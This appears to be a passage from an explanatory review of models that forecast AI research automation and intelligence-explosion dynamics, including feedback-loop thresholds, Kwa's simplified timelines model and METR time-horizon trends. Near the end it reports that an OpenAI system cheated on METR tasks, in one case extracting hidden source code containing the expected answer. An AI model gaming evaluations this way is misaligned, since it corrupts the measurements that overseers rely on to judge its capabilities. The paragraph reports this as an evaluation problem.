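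The estimate of the actual effect is very rough. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff, surveyed for a later system, Claude Mythos Preview, reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold.

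Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it is self-reported. It also measures gains on people's own tasks, and labour is only part of research. One study attributed about a third of training costs to salaries. If labour has a weight of one third in research, a fourfold gain for staff raises total research effort by 59 per cent, or 3 per cent per point. The loop would then be about five times too weak to sustain itself. Naam, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, concludes that it would need to be five to ten times stronger.

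However, nine per cent may be too low for recent years, because it is an average over the whole period and the effect has probably been growing. If the first eight points raised productivity by a fifth and the last eight accounted for the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent effect would be about 15 per cent per point.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of algorithmic progress, for the largest training runs, of 2.5-fold a year, which would raise the threshold to 18 per cent. Another, for all stages of development, is tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to 7 per cent, so the 9 per cent estimate would be high enough. That lower threshold assumes that research effort still only triples. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months, so effort may now be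 growing much faster, which would raise the threshold again.

The concept of effective compute depends on the assumption that better algorithms and more compute have the same effect, and there is evidence against that assumption. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that many algorithmic improvements deliver most of their benefit in large training runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports their estimate that efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold from changes that work equally well at any scale. If compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress might therefore be far slower than it has been. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because their employers kept buying more chips, and that researchers short of chips would look for other methods.

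The calibration also predates newer evidence. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public version. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* mentions critics who object to these omissions, or who point out that spending on compute has grown even faster than capabilities.

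Even if METR is right, the pace could have doubled with a feedback loop below the threshold, because Anthropic's compute was also growing. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, which are closer to narrow capabilities than to broad ones. Still, the estimate makes a very weak feedback loop less plausible.

### Apples within reach

The single measure of research effort conflicts with an earlier model by Cunningham himself. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. Humans can reach all of them. AI agents pick faster for the same money, but only up to a certain height. If a share h of the apples is within the agents' reach, then

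apples left = h × e^(−r_H × x_H − r_A × x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H × x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are spending on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples.

Suppose, with invented figures, that agents can find only 40 per cent of the improvements, and that the rates per million dollars are 0.1 for humans and 1 for agents. The first $1.8 million spent on agents finds a third of all the improvements, which would cost about $4.1 million with humans. The next $1.8 million spent on agents finds less than 6 per cent of the original total, while humans would find 11 per cent for the same money. The developer should therefore switch to humans after the first $1.8 million. Humans still find the same share of the remaining improvements per dollar as before, so the agents have brought a one-time jump. The next generation of agents brings another jump because it can find improvements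 that the first could not.

This undermines the assumption that all research effort is alike. Two thirds of the apples remain whether agents or humans picked the first third, so a model with a single number for progress treats the two trees as identical. But the agents can still reach 27 per cent of the original apples if humans did the picking, and only 7 per cent if agents did. Hiring a second group of humans would have very different results from running the agents again.

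A public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as quickly as possible provides some evidence for this pattern. Over 77 records, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. One human invention, a training method called Muon, saved 21 per cent, while two contributions from AI systems saved about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent. In a later METR experiment on the same problem, AI agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped once spending reached a few thousand dollars. Human work cost about $2,500 for each one per cent of extra speed and had no such early limit.

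The agents' curve comes from a single run, though, and a small public training problem may have few easy improvements left after many people have worked on it. Cunningham and Shetty also leave out the help AI gives human researchers and the possibility that a human discovery makes new improvements available to agents. They expect total progress to look smooth in practice, partly because developers release new systems often. Acceleration over many months could therefore be a series of jumps. It could even be self-sustaining, if enough undiscovered improvements are just slightly too hard for each generation of systems to find.

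This objection applies only partly to the calibration, which concerns the benefit of a better AI system, because a better system does bring new gains in the apple-picking model. It applies more strongly to Cunningham and colleagues' other method of estimating that benefit, which treats a better system as equivalent to more copies. On their figures, one more capability point is equivalent to about 16 to 35 per cent more copies, but in the apple-picking model no number of copies can replace an agent that reaches higher.

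### Better systems or more copies

Tadepalli makes a related objection to Jones's equation. Treating research labour as one quantity implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of such work it does per unit of inference compute.

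In Tadepalli's model, acceleration sustains itself only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans hold back progress. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI researchers has to spread across more and more tasks. The slower kind of progress therefore sets the limit, whereas Cunningham and colleagues add their loops together, so a strong one can make up for a weak one.

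How much the tasks left to humans limit research depends on how well progress on one task can make up for a lack of progress on another. Tadepalli takes a value for this from GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI automation. With that value, the number of automated tasks is a poor guide to the speed-up, because unlimited compute could raise research capacity at most sixfold if AI could do half the tasks, but about 370-fold if it could do nine tenths.

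Tadepalli expresses each kind of progress as a return that must exceed 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95 per cent range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it reflects ranges chosen to span the published evidence. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 per cent of simulations, so that finding seems firmer. However, the model leaves out experimental compute, so neither return measures whether a shortage of experiments is holding research back.

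### Can labour replace computing power?

A million AI researchers with no extra chips would achieve little if research needs experiments in a fixed proportion to ideas, but they might achieve a great deal if clever design can replace computing power. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another using the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms raise their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by one per cent. The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either eventually limits output.

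*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows how much depends on this number. Suppose the elasticity of progress to its own level is 0.4, as before, and its elasticity to research effort is 0.7. If labour and compute are substitutes, and AI can do all the researchers' work, the relevant sum is 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1, and progress explodes. If labour and compute are complements, compute eventually limits research effort, and only the 0.4 counts.

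Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes. They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs grew so fast that these experiments became more expensive even as chips became cheaper, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

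The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of large experiments a company could run never changes in their data. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently, which changes the result from substitutes to complements.

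Even if we knew that researchers and compute were complements, the possible speed-up from AI researchers would remain very uncertain. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83. Unlimited AI researchers with today's chips would then speed up software progress by a factor of about 30, enough to fit a decade's progress into four months. If the elasticity were 0.5 and both inputs had equal weight, the limit would be a factor of 2. The inputs are complements in both cases, but a government would want to prepare for them very differently.

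### Far outside the data

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill object to applying Jones's equation to AI research at all. Jones devised it for whole economies, in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few per cent a year. An intelligence explosion would multiply research labour by orders of magnitude within a few years, and nobody has observed how research responds to such an increase.

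The equation sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. With λ at 0.5, a millionfold increase in research labour would speed up progress a thousandfold, and a year's worth of progress would take about nine hours. Many experiments take longer than that to run, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by the economist Philip Trammell, in which the existing level of software limits how much a sudden increase in researchers can add. This model is more realistic but harder to estimate.

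*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from the research group Forethought, avoids part of this problem by including compute for experiments as a separate input. But it holds that compute constant and assumes that AI has already automated the research, so it too describes conditions that nobody has observed.

Data from ordinary conditions don't settle the question either. Using the number of published papers to measure research effort, Ho and Whitfill found returns above 1 for language models, with a central estimate of 1.89 in Tadepalli's list. Their growth rates for OpenAI's staff and compute imply returns of about 0.96. Both figures apply when staff and chips increase together. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if the number of chips stays fixed and compute accounts for two thirds of research effort, returns fall to a third of these values, well below 1.

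### The case for simple models

These objections are strong reasons not to use the models to declare whether AI progress will explode. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The conditions indicate whether growth would speed up or slow down from a given point, as long as the elasticities don't change, but they don't give dates.

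The models are more useful for locating a disagreement. One person may expect an explosion in AI progress because AI writes most of a developer's code, and another may doubt it because chips are scarce. In these models, the first claim is about how research effort responds to capability, and the second is about how easily labour replaces compute.

Simple models also reduce what researchers have to measure. Nobody knows the full formula by which humans, AI systems and experiments combine to produce better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues need only its current slope, which a developer could estimate by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Ho and Whitfill, who doubt the models, also want such experiments.

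The choice of model matters more when comparing policies. Tadepalli calculates that lowering the efficiency return by about 6 per cent, from 1.07 to 1, would prevent a self-sustaining acceleration however fast capability improved. But the return could be anywhere from 0.45 to 2.52, so the 6 per cent figure means little. The advice to target efficiency also depends on the assumption that progress in efficiency and progress in capability cannot make up for each other. A government that relied on Cunningham and colleagues' single measure of research effort would have no reason to follow that advice. Modellers who use more parameters, such as Thomas Kwa in an eight-parameter forecast, must make the same choice about how human and AI labour combine.

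## One forecast built with 33 parameters and with 8

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses 33 parameters to predict when AI systems will take over AI research and how fast progress will be after that. In February 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa described a version with 8 parameters in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa spent about 15 hours on it. Both models cover the same kind of company over the same years, so comparing them shows some of what the other 25 parameters contribute.

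### Three stages in the larger model

The AI Futures Project's forecasters divide the future into three stages, though the same formulas apply throughout.

The first stage ends with an automated coder, an AI that can replace a developer's whole coding staff. To estimate when it will arrive, the forecasters start from METR's measurements of time horizons and guess the time horizon an automated coder would need. Daniel Kokotajlo's median guess was three years of human work, and Eli Lifland's was about 125 years. They then estimate how much effective compute it would take to build a system with that time horizon.

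AI systems with less effective compute than the automated coder can do only some coding tasks. The share they can do follows an S-shaped curve that passes through an estimate of how much AI helps programmers today and reaches 100 per cent at the automated coder. Two things limit how much the extra coding labour speeds up research. Working in parallel has diminishing returns, so four times as many coders do only about as much as the original number working twice as fast. Coders also need computing power to run the experiments they have coded.

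In the second stage, AI systems take over research taste, which here includes learning from experiments as well as choosing them. The model assumes the best researcher in a thousand gets 3.7 times as much out of an experiment as the median. As AI systems improve, they replace the people whose taste they surpass. At first these are only the weakest researchers, so average taste rises slowly. Later everyone relies on the AI's judgement, and average taste rises as fast as the AI improves. Research effort is average taste multiplied by the rate of experiments, and Jones's equation converts it into algorithmic progress. The stage ends when an AI matches the best human researcher.

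The third stage is self-improvement after full automation. Better algorithms give AI systems better taste, which helps them find still better algorithms. This loop accelerates by itself only if taste improves faster than discoveries get harder to make. With Lifland's median settings, taste improves slightly too slowly, so each doubling of research speed takes 20 per cent longer than the one before. But the parameters are so uncertain that the doublings get shorter in 38 per cent of simulations.

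### Two equations

Kwa leaves out time horizons and research taste, and treats coding as part of research in general. What remains is a progress equation and an automation equation:

increase in S per year = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

The progress equation is Jones's equation with automation and computing power added. Kwa writes the automation equation as a logistic function, which is the same relationship in another form.

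| Symbol | Meaning | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| S | Algorithmic efficiency | Growing fivefold a year in January 2026 |
| C | Computing power | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |
| L | Human research labour | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10 per cent a year |
| f | Share of research tasks that AI can do | 25 to 50 per cent in January 2026 |
| α | Returns to labour | About 0.1 to 0.35 |
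| ζ | Returns to computing power | About 0.5 to 0.9 |
| β | How quickly improvements get harder to find | 0.3 to 1 |
| E | Effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks | Follows from today's f |
| v | How quickly automation rises with effective compute | 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2 |

Kwa assumes that people work only on tasks that AI can't do, and that AI finishes its tasks so quickly that nobody has to wait for them. If AI automates half the tasks, people can put twice as much work into each remaining task, so effective labour doubles. If AI automates 99 per cent, effective labour rises a hundredfold.

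Research output rises far less. With α at 0.225 and ζ at 0.675, both near the middle of Kwa's ranges, automating half the tasks raises output by 17 per cent, and automating 99 per cent multiplies it by only 2.8. One year's growth in computing power at the current rate multiplies output by 1.9, so automating 99 per cent of tasks has the same direct effect as about 19 months of that growth.

How much these gains speed up algorithmic progress depends on β. With the same exponents, growth in chips and staff raises research output 2.2-fold a year even without further automation. To keep efficiency growing fivefold a year, output must rise 1.6-fold a year if β is 0.3, 2.2-fold if β is 0.5, and fivefold if β is 1. Progress therefore speeds up if β is at the bottom of Kwa's range and slows sharply if it is at the top.

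Under the automation equation, if 1/v is 3, going from 50 to 73 per cent automation takes 20 times more effective compute, and going from 50 to 99 per cent takes about a million times more. After that, each tenfold cut in the human share of the work takes roughly another thousandfold increase in effective compute. The value of v is very uncertain. Across Kwa's range for v, going from 50 to 99 per cent takes from about a thousand to 240 million times more effective compute.

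Effective compute in Kwa's model starts out growing 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), a rate that would produce a millionfold increase in under six years. Suppose that growth continued, and that AI could do 37.5 per cent of research tasks at the start of 2026, the middle of Kwa's range. With 1/v at 3, AI would reach 95 per cent in early 2030 and 99 per cent around the start of 2032.

### What the small model predicts

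Kwa ran many simulations with randomly drawn parameters, and the median result was close to this rough calculation. The note's summary gives late 2032 for 99 per cent automation and a later passage gives mid-2032, but the difference hardly matters because Kwa puts little weight on the exact date. In most simulations, research output in 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times today's.

The date depends most on β and v. Setting β at 0.9 delays the median only to 2034, and 1/v must be above 3.6 for slow automation to delay it to 2036. Kwa concludes that a date after 2036 would require high values of both β and 1/v. The other parameters matter much less. Even whether labour or computing power contributes more to research has little effect, because both grow quickly in this model and output rises quickly either way.

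Kwa also claims that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. Guessed parameters can't support such a strong claim. In the forum thread on *A simpler AI timelines model*, one of the larger model's builders called the small model "implausibly confident" that 99 per cent automation would come before 2040. Kwa agreed that a view that takes everything into account should be more uncertain than the model's output.

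### Which way each change moves the date

Kwa lists seven differences between the models, and says that only the treatment of labour and computing power brings the date forward.

| Subject | Larger model | Kwa's model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution between tasks | More work on one task makes up slightly for less on another | None | Later |
| Speed of automated tasks | AI is at first only somewhat faster than human coders | AI is never the bottleneck | Probably earlier |
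| Full automation | AI can eventually do all coding | AI approaches 100 per cent but never reaches it | Later |
| Labour and computing power | A shortage of either eventually limits progress | More of one can always make up for less of the other | Earlier |
| Time horizons | Determine the effective compute an automated coder needs | Not used | Depends on the values chosen |
| Accelerating trend | Each doubling of the time horizon can be easier than the last | Automation follows a fixed curve | Later |
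| Research taste | A separate skill, with about six parameters | Not separate from other research work | Later, mostly after AI has automated coding |

Kwa seems to be wrong about the speed of automated tasks, since removing a possible bottleneck should make the date earlier. Dropping time horizons could make it earlier or later.

A simplification can be harmless for one question and serious for another, as the treatment of labour and computing power shows. In the larger model, the elasticity of substitution between them is about 0.87, so they are slight complements. Kwa uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula that fixes the elasticity at 1. If both inputs have equal weight and computing power stays fixed, a hundredfold increase in labour raises output tenfold in Kwa's formula and 6.7-fold in the larger model's. A millionfold increase raises output 1,000-fold in Kwa's formula but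 only 43-fold in the larger model's.

Kwa expects the ratio of labour to computing power to change by a factor of only 10 to 100 over the period of interest. The builder who replied accepted that the formula is a reasonable approximation in that case, but pointed out that the ratio changes more in the larger model because that model allows full automation of coding. Another commenter tried a formula with bottlenecks in Kwa's model and found a delay of perhaps two years, which was shorter than they had expected because economists usually consider the bottleneck parameter crucial.

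The assumption about tasks also has a moderate effect. If AI did 99 per cent of the tasks instantly, effective labour would rise a thousandfold under the larger model's value for substitution, instead of a hundredfold. With α at 0.225, research output would rise by a factor of 4.7 instead of 2.8. That difference is equivalent to about ten months of growth in computing power.

### A factor that moves the date by 21 years

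Kwa's main complaint about the larger model concerns a parameter for whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the last. Varying it can move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

A simplified calculation shows why it matters so much whether doublings get easier. Going from a time horizon of four hours to one of 125 working years takes about 16 doublings. If each takes 5.5 months, the total is a little over seven years. If the first takes 5.5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the total is under four years. The gap is wider in the full model because computing power grows more slowly in later years, which further delays a forecast that still needs many doublings by then. With Kokotajlo's other settings, assuming that doublings never get easier delays the automated coder by five years, from 2029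 to 2034.

Kwa doubts that anyone can determine this parameter, because it is unclear what a time horizon of several years means. Someone who spends three years on a project gets feedback from managers and colleagues, and nobody has specified how much feedback an AI would get.

Kwa prefers to start from uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the work that staff can do. In the small model, uplift is 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of tasks that AI can do, so an uplift of 1.6 means that f is 37.5 per cent. Researchers can estimate uplift with randomised trials or, less reliably, by asking a developer's employees.

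In the forum thread, Kwa argued that even guesses about uplift are evidence against the latest dates. If uplift was 1.6 at the start of 2026, and AI could do at most 20 per cent of the tasks a year earlier, automation must be rising steeply. Kwa estimated that this would put the date before about 2045, even if the time horizon's doublings never got easier. If automation kept moving along its curve at the pace those two figures imply, it would reach 99 per cent in late 2031.

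The argument is very sensitive to both figures. Kwa took the uplift of 1.6 from the AI Futures Project's website, which was out of date. One of the project's forecasters corrected it to 1.8, which moves the calculated date from late 2031 to early 2030. If the uplift was 1.6 but AI could already do 30 per cent of the tasks at the start of 2025, the date becomes 2041. Kwa acknowledged that there were no hard data on uplift yet.

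Another commenter objected that Kwa treated a wide range of dates as a flaw, when the future may be that uncertain. Kwa replied that the ranges in both models are educated guesses, and that reasonable guesses about uplift lead to a narrower range of dates. Kwa may be right, but leaving out an uncertain factor narrows the range even if nobody has learned anything, so the narrower range would count in the small model's favour only if someone measured uplift well.

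### Are the conclusions robust?

Kwa concludes that the larger model's conclusions are "fairly robust to simplifications". Both models broadly agree that AI will do nearly all AI research by the early to middle 2030s if computing power and algorithms keep improving at roughly the rates Kwa assumes. The larger model includes accelerating time horizons, superhuman taste and full automation. Kwa's model has none of these, so the result does not require them.

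The dates are harder to compare because they are for different milestones. The larger model's output in December 2025 put the automated coder, which does only the coding, in 2029 with Kokotajlo's settings and in late 2030 with Lifland's. Kwa's date is for automating 99 per cent of all AI research. In the forum thread, Kwa treats automating 95 per cent of research as roughly equivalent to fully automating coding. The constant-growth calculation gives early 2030 for 95 per cent, which is close to the larger model's dates. If the 99 per cent threshold is used instead, the small model's date is about two or three years later than the larger model's.

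The agreement is also weaker evidence because the models are not independent. Both use Jones's equation and an S-shaped automation curve, and Kwa chose the growth of computing power after 2030 to approximate the larger model's figures. Kwa's guesses came from other forecasting models and from asking around. If forecasters share a mistaken belief about how fast algorithms improve, it will affect both models, and we couldn't detect it from their agreement. Neither model has a separate term for training data, which one commenter found troubling.

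Kwa also changed seven things at once, along with many parameter values. Some changes bring the date forward and others push it back, so they may have partly cancelled out. Testing this would require making the changes one at a time with the other parameters fixed, and Kwa's note doesn't report such a test.

The commenter who added bottlenecks also set β so high that algorithms stopped improving. The model still reached 99 per cent automation by 2045, through growth in computing power alone. The forecast therefore looks robust to errors about algorithmic progress, but it depends heavily on the automation curve and the assumed supply of chips.

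Kwa agreed that the shape of the automation curve is very important and asked for ideas on how to measure it. Kwa chose a logistic curve partly because it is the simplest one that stays between 0 and 100 per cent. It also fits the intuition that, once AI does most of the work, each further gain in capability automates a constant fraction of what remains.

The last tasks may be harder than that. Suppose 1/v is 3 until AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and 6 from then on. With effective compute growing 13-fold a year, going from 90 to 99 per cent would take 5.6 years instead of 2.8. If AI can do only a quarter to a half of the tasks today, as Kwa assumes, we can't tell from current data whether 1/v will rise like this. Testing the model on earlier years wouldn't help, and Kwa thinks such a test is probably impossible because AI automated so little research before 2025.

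Guesses about parameter values can matter as much as the number of parameters. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published about three months after the original model, moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The forecasters attributed this mainly to new measurements of time horizons and revised parameter guesses. Nearly all of the model's structure stayed the same, but the forecast moved by about as much as the apparent gap between the two models' forecasts.

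### From eight parameters to three

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project, which built the larger model, had accepted much of Kwa's criticism. It wrote in an update that month that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", and it gave most weight to coding uplift instead. It also presented a model with three parameters, which gives similar dates for the automated coder.

Kokotajlo's median estimates are that current uplift is 2, that its excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder arrives in spring 2028. Readers can check this calculation by hand and easily see how much each guess matters. Based on a METR study, Kokotajlo regards 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for current uplift. Starting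 from 1.04 with the same doubling time would delay the automated coder by only about two years, to spring 2030.

The doubling time is the weakest of the three estimates. It relies partly on the survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, up from 1.25-fold in a survey seven months earlier. The forecasters argue that a constant exaggeration wouldn't explain such a rapid rise, but the exaggeration may have grown as enthusiasm for the tools spread. The earlier survey also covered only some of the heaviest users, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

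The AI Futures Project now has three ways of estimating when the automated coder will arrive, based on uplift, developers' revenue and time horizons. All three give similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same people chose the parameters for all three. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting the uplift parameters. The three methods also share the rest of the larger model, including its assumptions about future computing power.

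### What happens after automation

None of this helps predict how fast AI will progress once AI does the research. The three-parameter model stops at the automated coder, and Kwa intended the eight-parameter model only for predicting when AI will automate research.

Kwa's equations can be run past that point, but the parameter ranges already determine whether progress can sustain its own acceleration. With labour and computing power fixed, the condition is

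(1 − β) + α × f × v > 1

This has the same form as Cunningham and colleagues' condition for their basic feedback loop. The strength of the loop through automation, α × f × v, is greatest when f is close to 1. Even with the most favourable values in Kwa's ranges, the total is only 0.7 + 0.35 × 0.67, or 0.93, so no simulation can produce a self-sustaining acceleration. The forum version of the note attributes this partly to the choice of parameters. That is correct, since the same equations would allow an acceleration with a β of 0.2. In the larger model, improvements in research taste can be enough to produce one.

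A government that wants to know how much warning it will have needs this part of the larger model. With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26 per cent chance that superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task, will follow the automated coder within a year, and a 43 per cent chance that it will follow within three years. Kwa warns that progress could be faster than the small model predicts if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient.

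But the larger model is much less reliable on this question than on when automation will arrive. Nobody has seen an AI with superhuman research taste, and the forecasters checked one of their assumptions about human taste against a survey with only 12 responses. Kokotajlo also trusts the model less for this period.

Even with 33 parameters, the original model also left out an important delay. A developer can't benefit fully from a better training algorithm until it has used the algorithm to train a new system. This delay hardly matters when progress takes years, but it matters a great deal if AI systems are supposed to improve many times over within a few months. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added the training runs to the model, which made very fast progress after automation less likely in its forecast.

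## Extrapolating a single measured trend

The simplest way to model AI research is to pick one measure of what AI systems can do, fit a curve to its past values and extend the curve. The model leaves out researchers, chips and algorithms. Its starting value and growth rate both come from data, so nobody has to guess how labour and computing power combine. But the forecaster must assume that whatever causes progress will keep producing the same pattern.

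Forecasters most often extrapolate METR's time horizon. It was central to the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027.

### From test results to a doubling time

METR starts with a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a clear goal that a computer can check. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. An AI system then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

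chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the 50 per cent time horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is one half. If H is four hours and b is 1, the system has a 20 per cent chance of success on a 16-hour task and an 80 per cent chance on a one-hour task, so its 80 per cent time horizon is one hour.

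These chances are averages over many tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR then plots the logarithm of H against the release dates of the best systems and fits a straight line to the points. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. H grows about 3.3-fold a year if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four.

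### Which years to include

METR's original dataset of March 2025 gave a doubling time of about seven months for the period since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January 2026 with 228 tasks instead of 170. In that update, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes. The last column below shows how long each trend would take to get from there to 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work.

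| Systems released since | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Growth per year, 228 tasks | Years to reach 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold | 4.6 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 3.1 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | 2.1 |

Changing the starting year more than halves the forecast, and changing the tasks affects it too. For systems released since 2023, the new tasks cut the doubling time by a fifth, because they lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, but METR had reused its old estimates for the three earliest systems.

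Which years to include depends on why progress sped up, so more data can't fully settle the choice. Epoch AI dates a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's trend to October 2024. At roughly that time, developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for correct results. If those methods permanently raised the growth rate, the earlier years are irrelevant, but if the boost was temporary, the long-run trend is the better guide. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets, because developers could then no longer increase spending on it much faster than their total spending.

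Early results in 2026 favoured the shorter window. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra raised the figure in case the recent speed-up was real. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR soon estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and that by March the forecast already looked much too low. But METR's 95 per cent interval for that system ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and a true value at the bottom of that range would mean the time horizon had not grown since Opus 4.5.

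Another extrapolation also underestimated progress. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that the time horizon for problems AI systems solve without writing out their reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same researchers, later gave an estimate of 15 to 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI system released in September 2026. Both misses come from the same burst of progress, so they don't show that extrapolating long-run trends usually gives underestimates.

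### Problems with the measurement

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI system that cheated more often than any public system METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, and this gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40). Discarding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, the choice of how to score cheating makes as much difference as 18 months of progress.

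The intervals are so wide because METR has few tasks that the best systems still fail, and it needs such tasks to estimate the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those. It regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's David Rein warned readers that the result for Opus 4.6 was very imprecise.

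METR's method also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-estimated the time horizons of 26 systems. He found that difficulty for AI is nearly flat across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises steadily with task length below and above that range. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best systems crossed the flat range between 2023, when GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes. Some of the rapid growth in those years may therefore reflect the particular tasks METR used, which is a reason to distrust the shortest doubling times.

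Even a perfectly measured time horizon would cover only one kind of work. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that the people METR timed were a small, biased sample. METR accepts that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and it compares its contractors to new hires who don't know the project.

Developers' records suggest that the difference is large. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents' 50 per cent time horizon on OpenAI's work was therefore probably between two and three hours. Much earlier, METR had estimated a horizon of 12 hours for a system released in February. Success also varied by type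 of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished systems.

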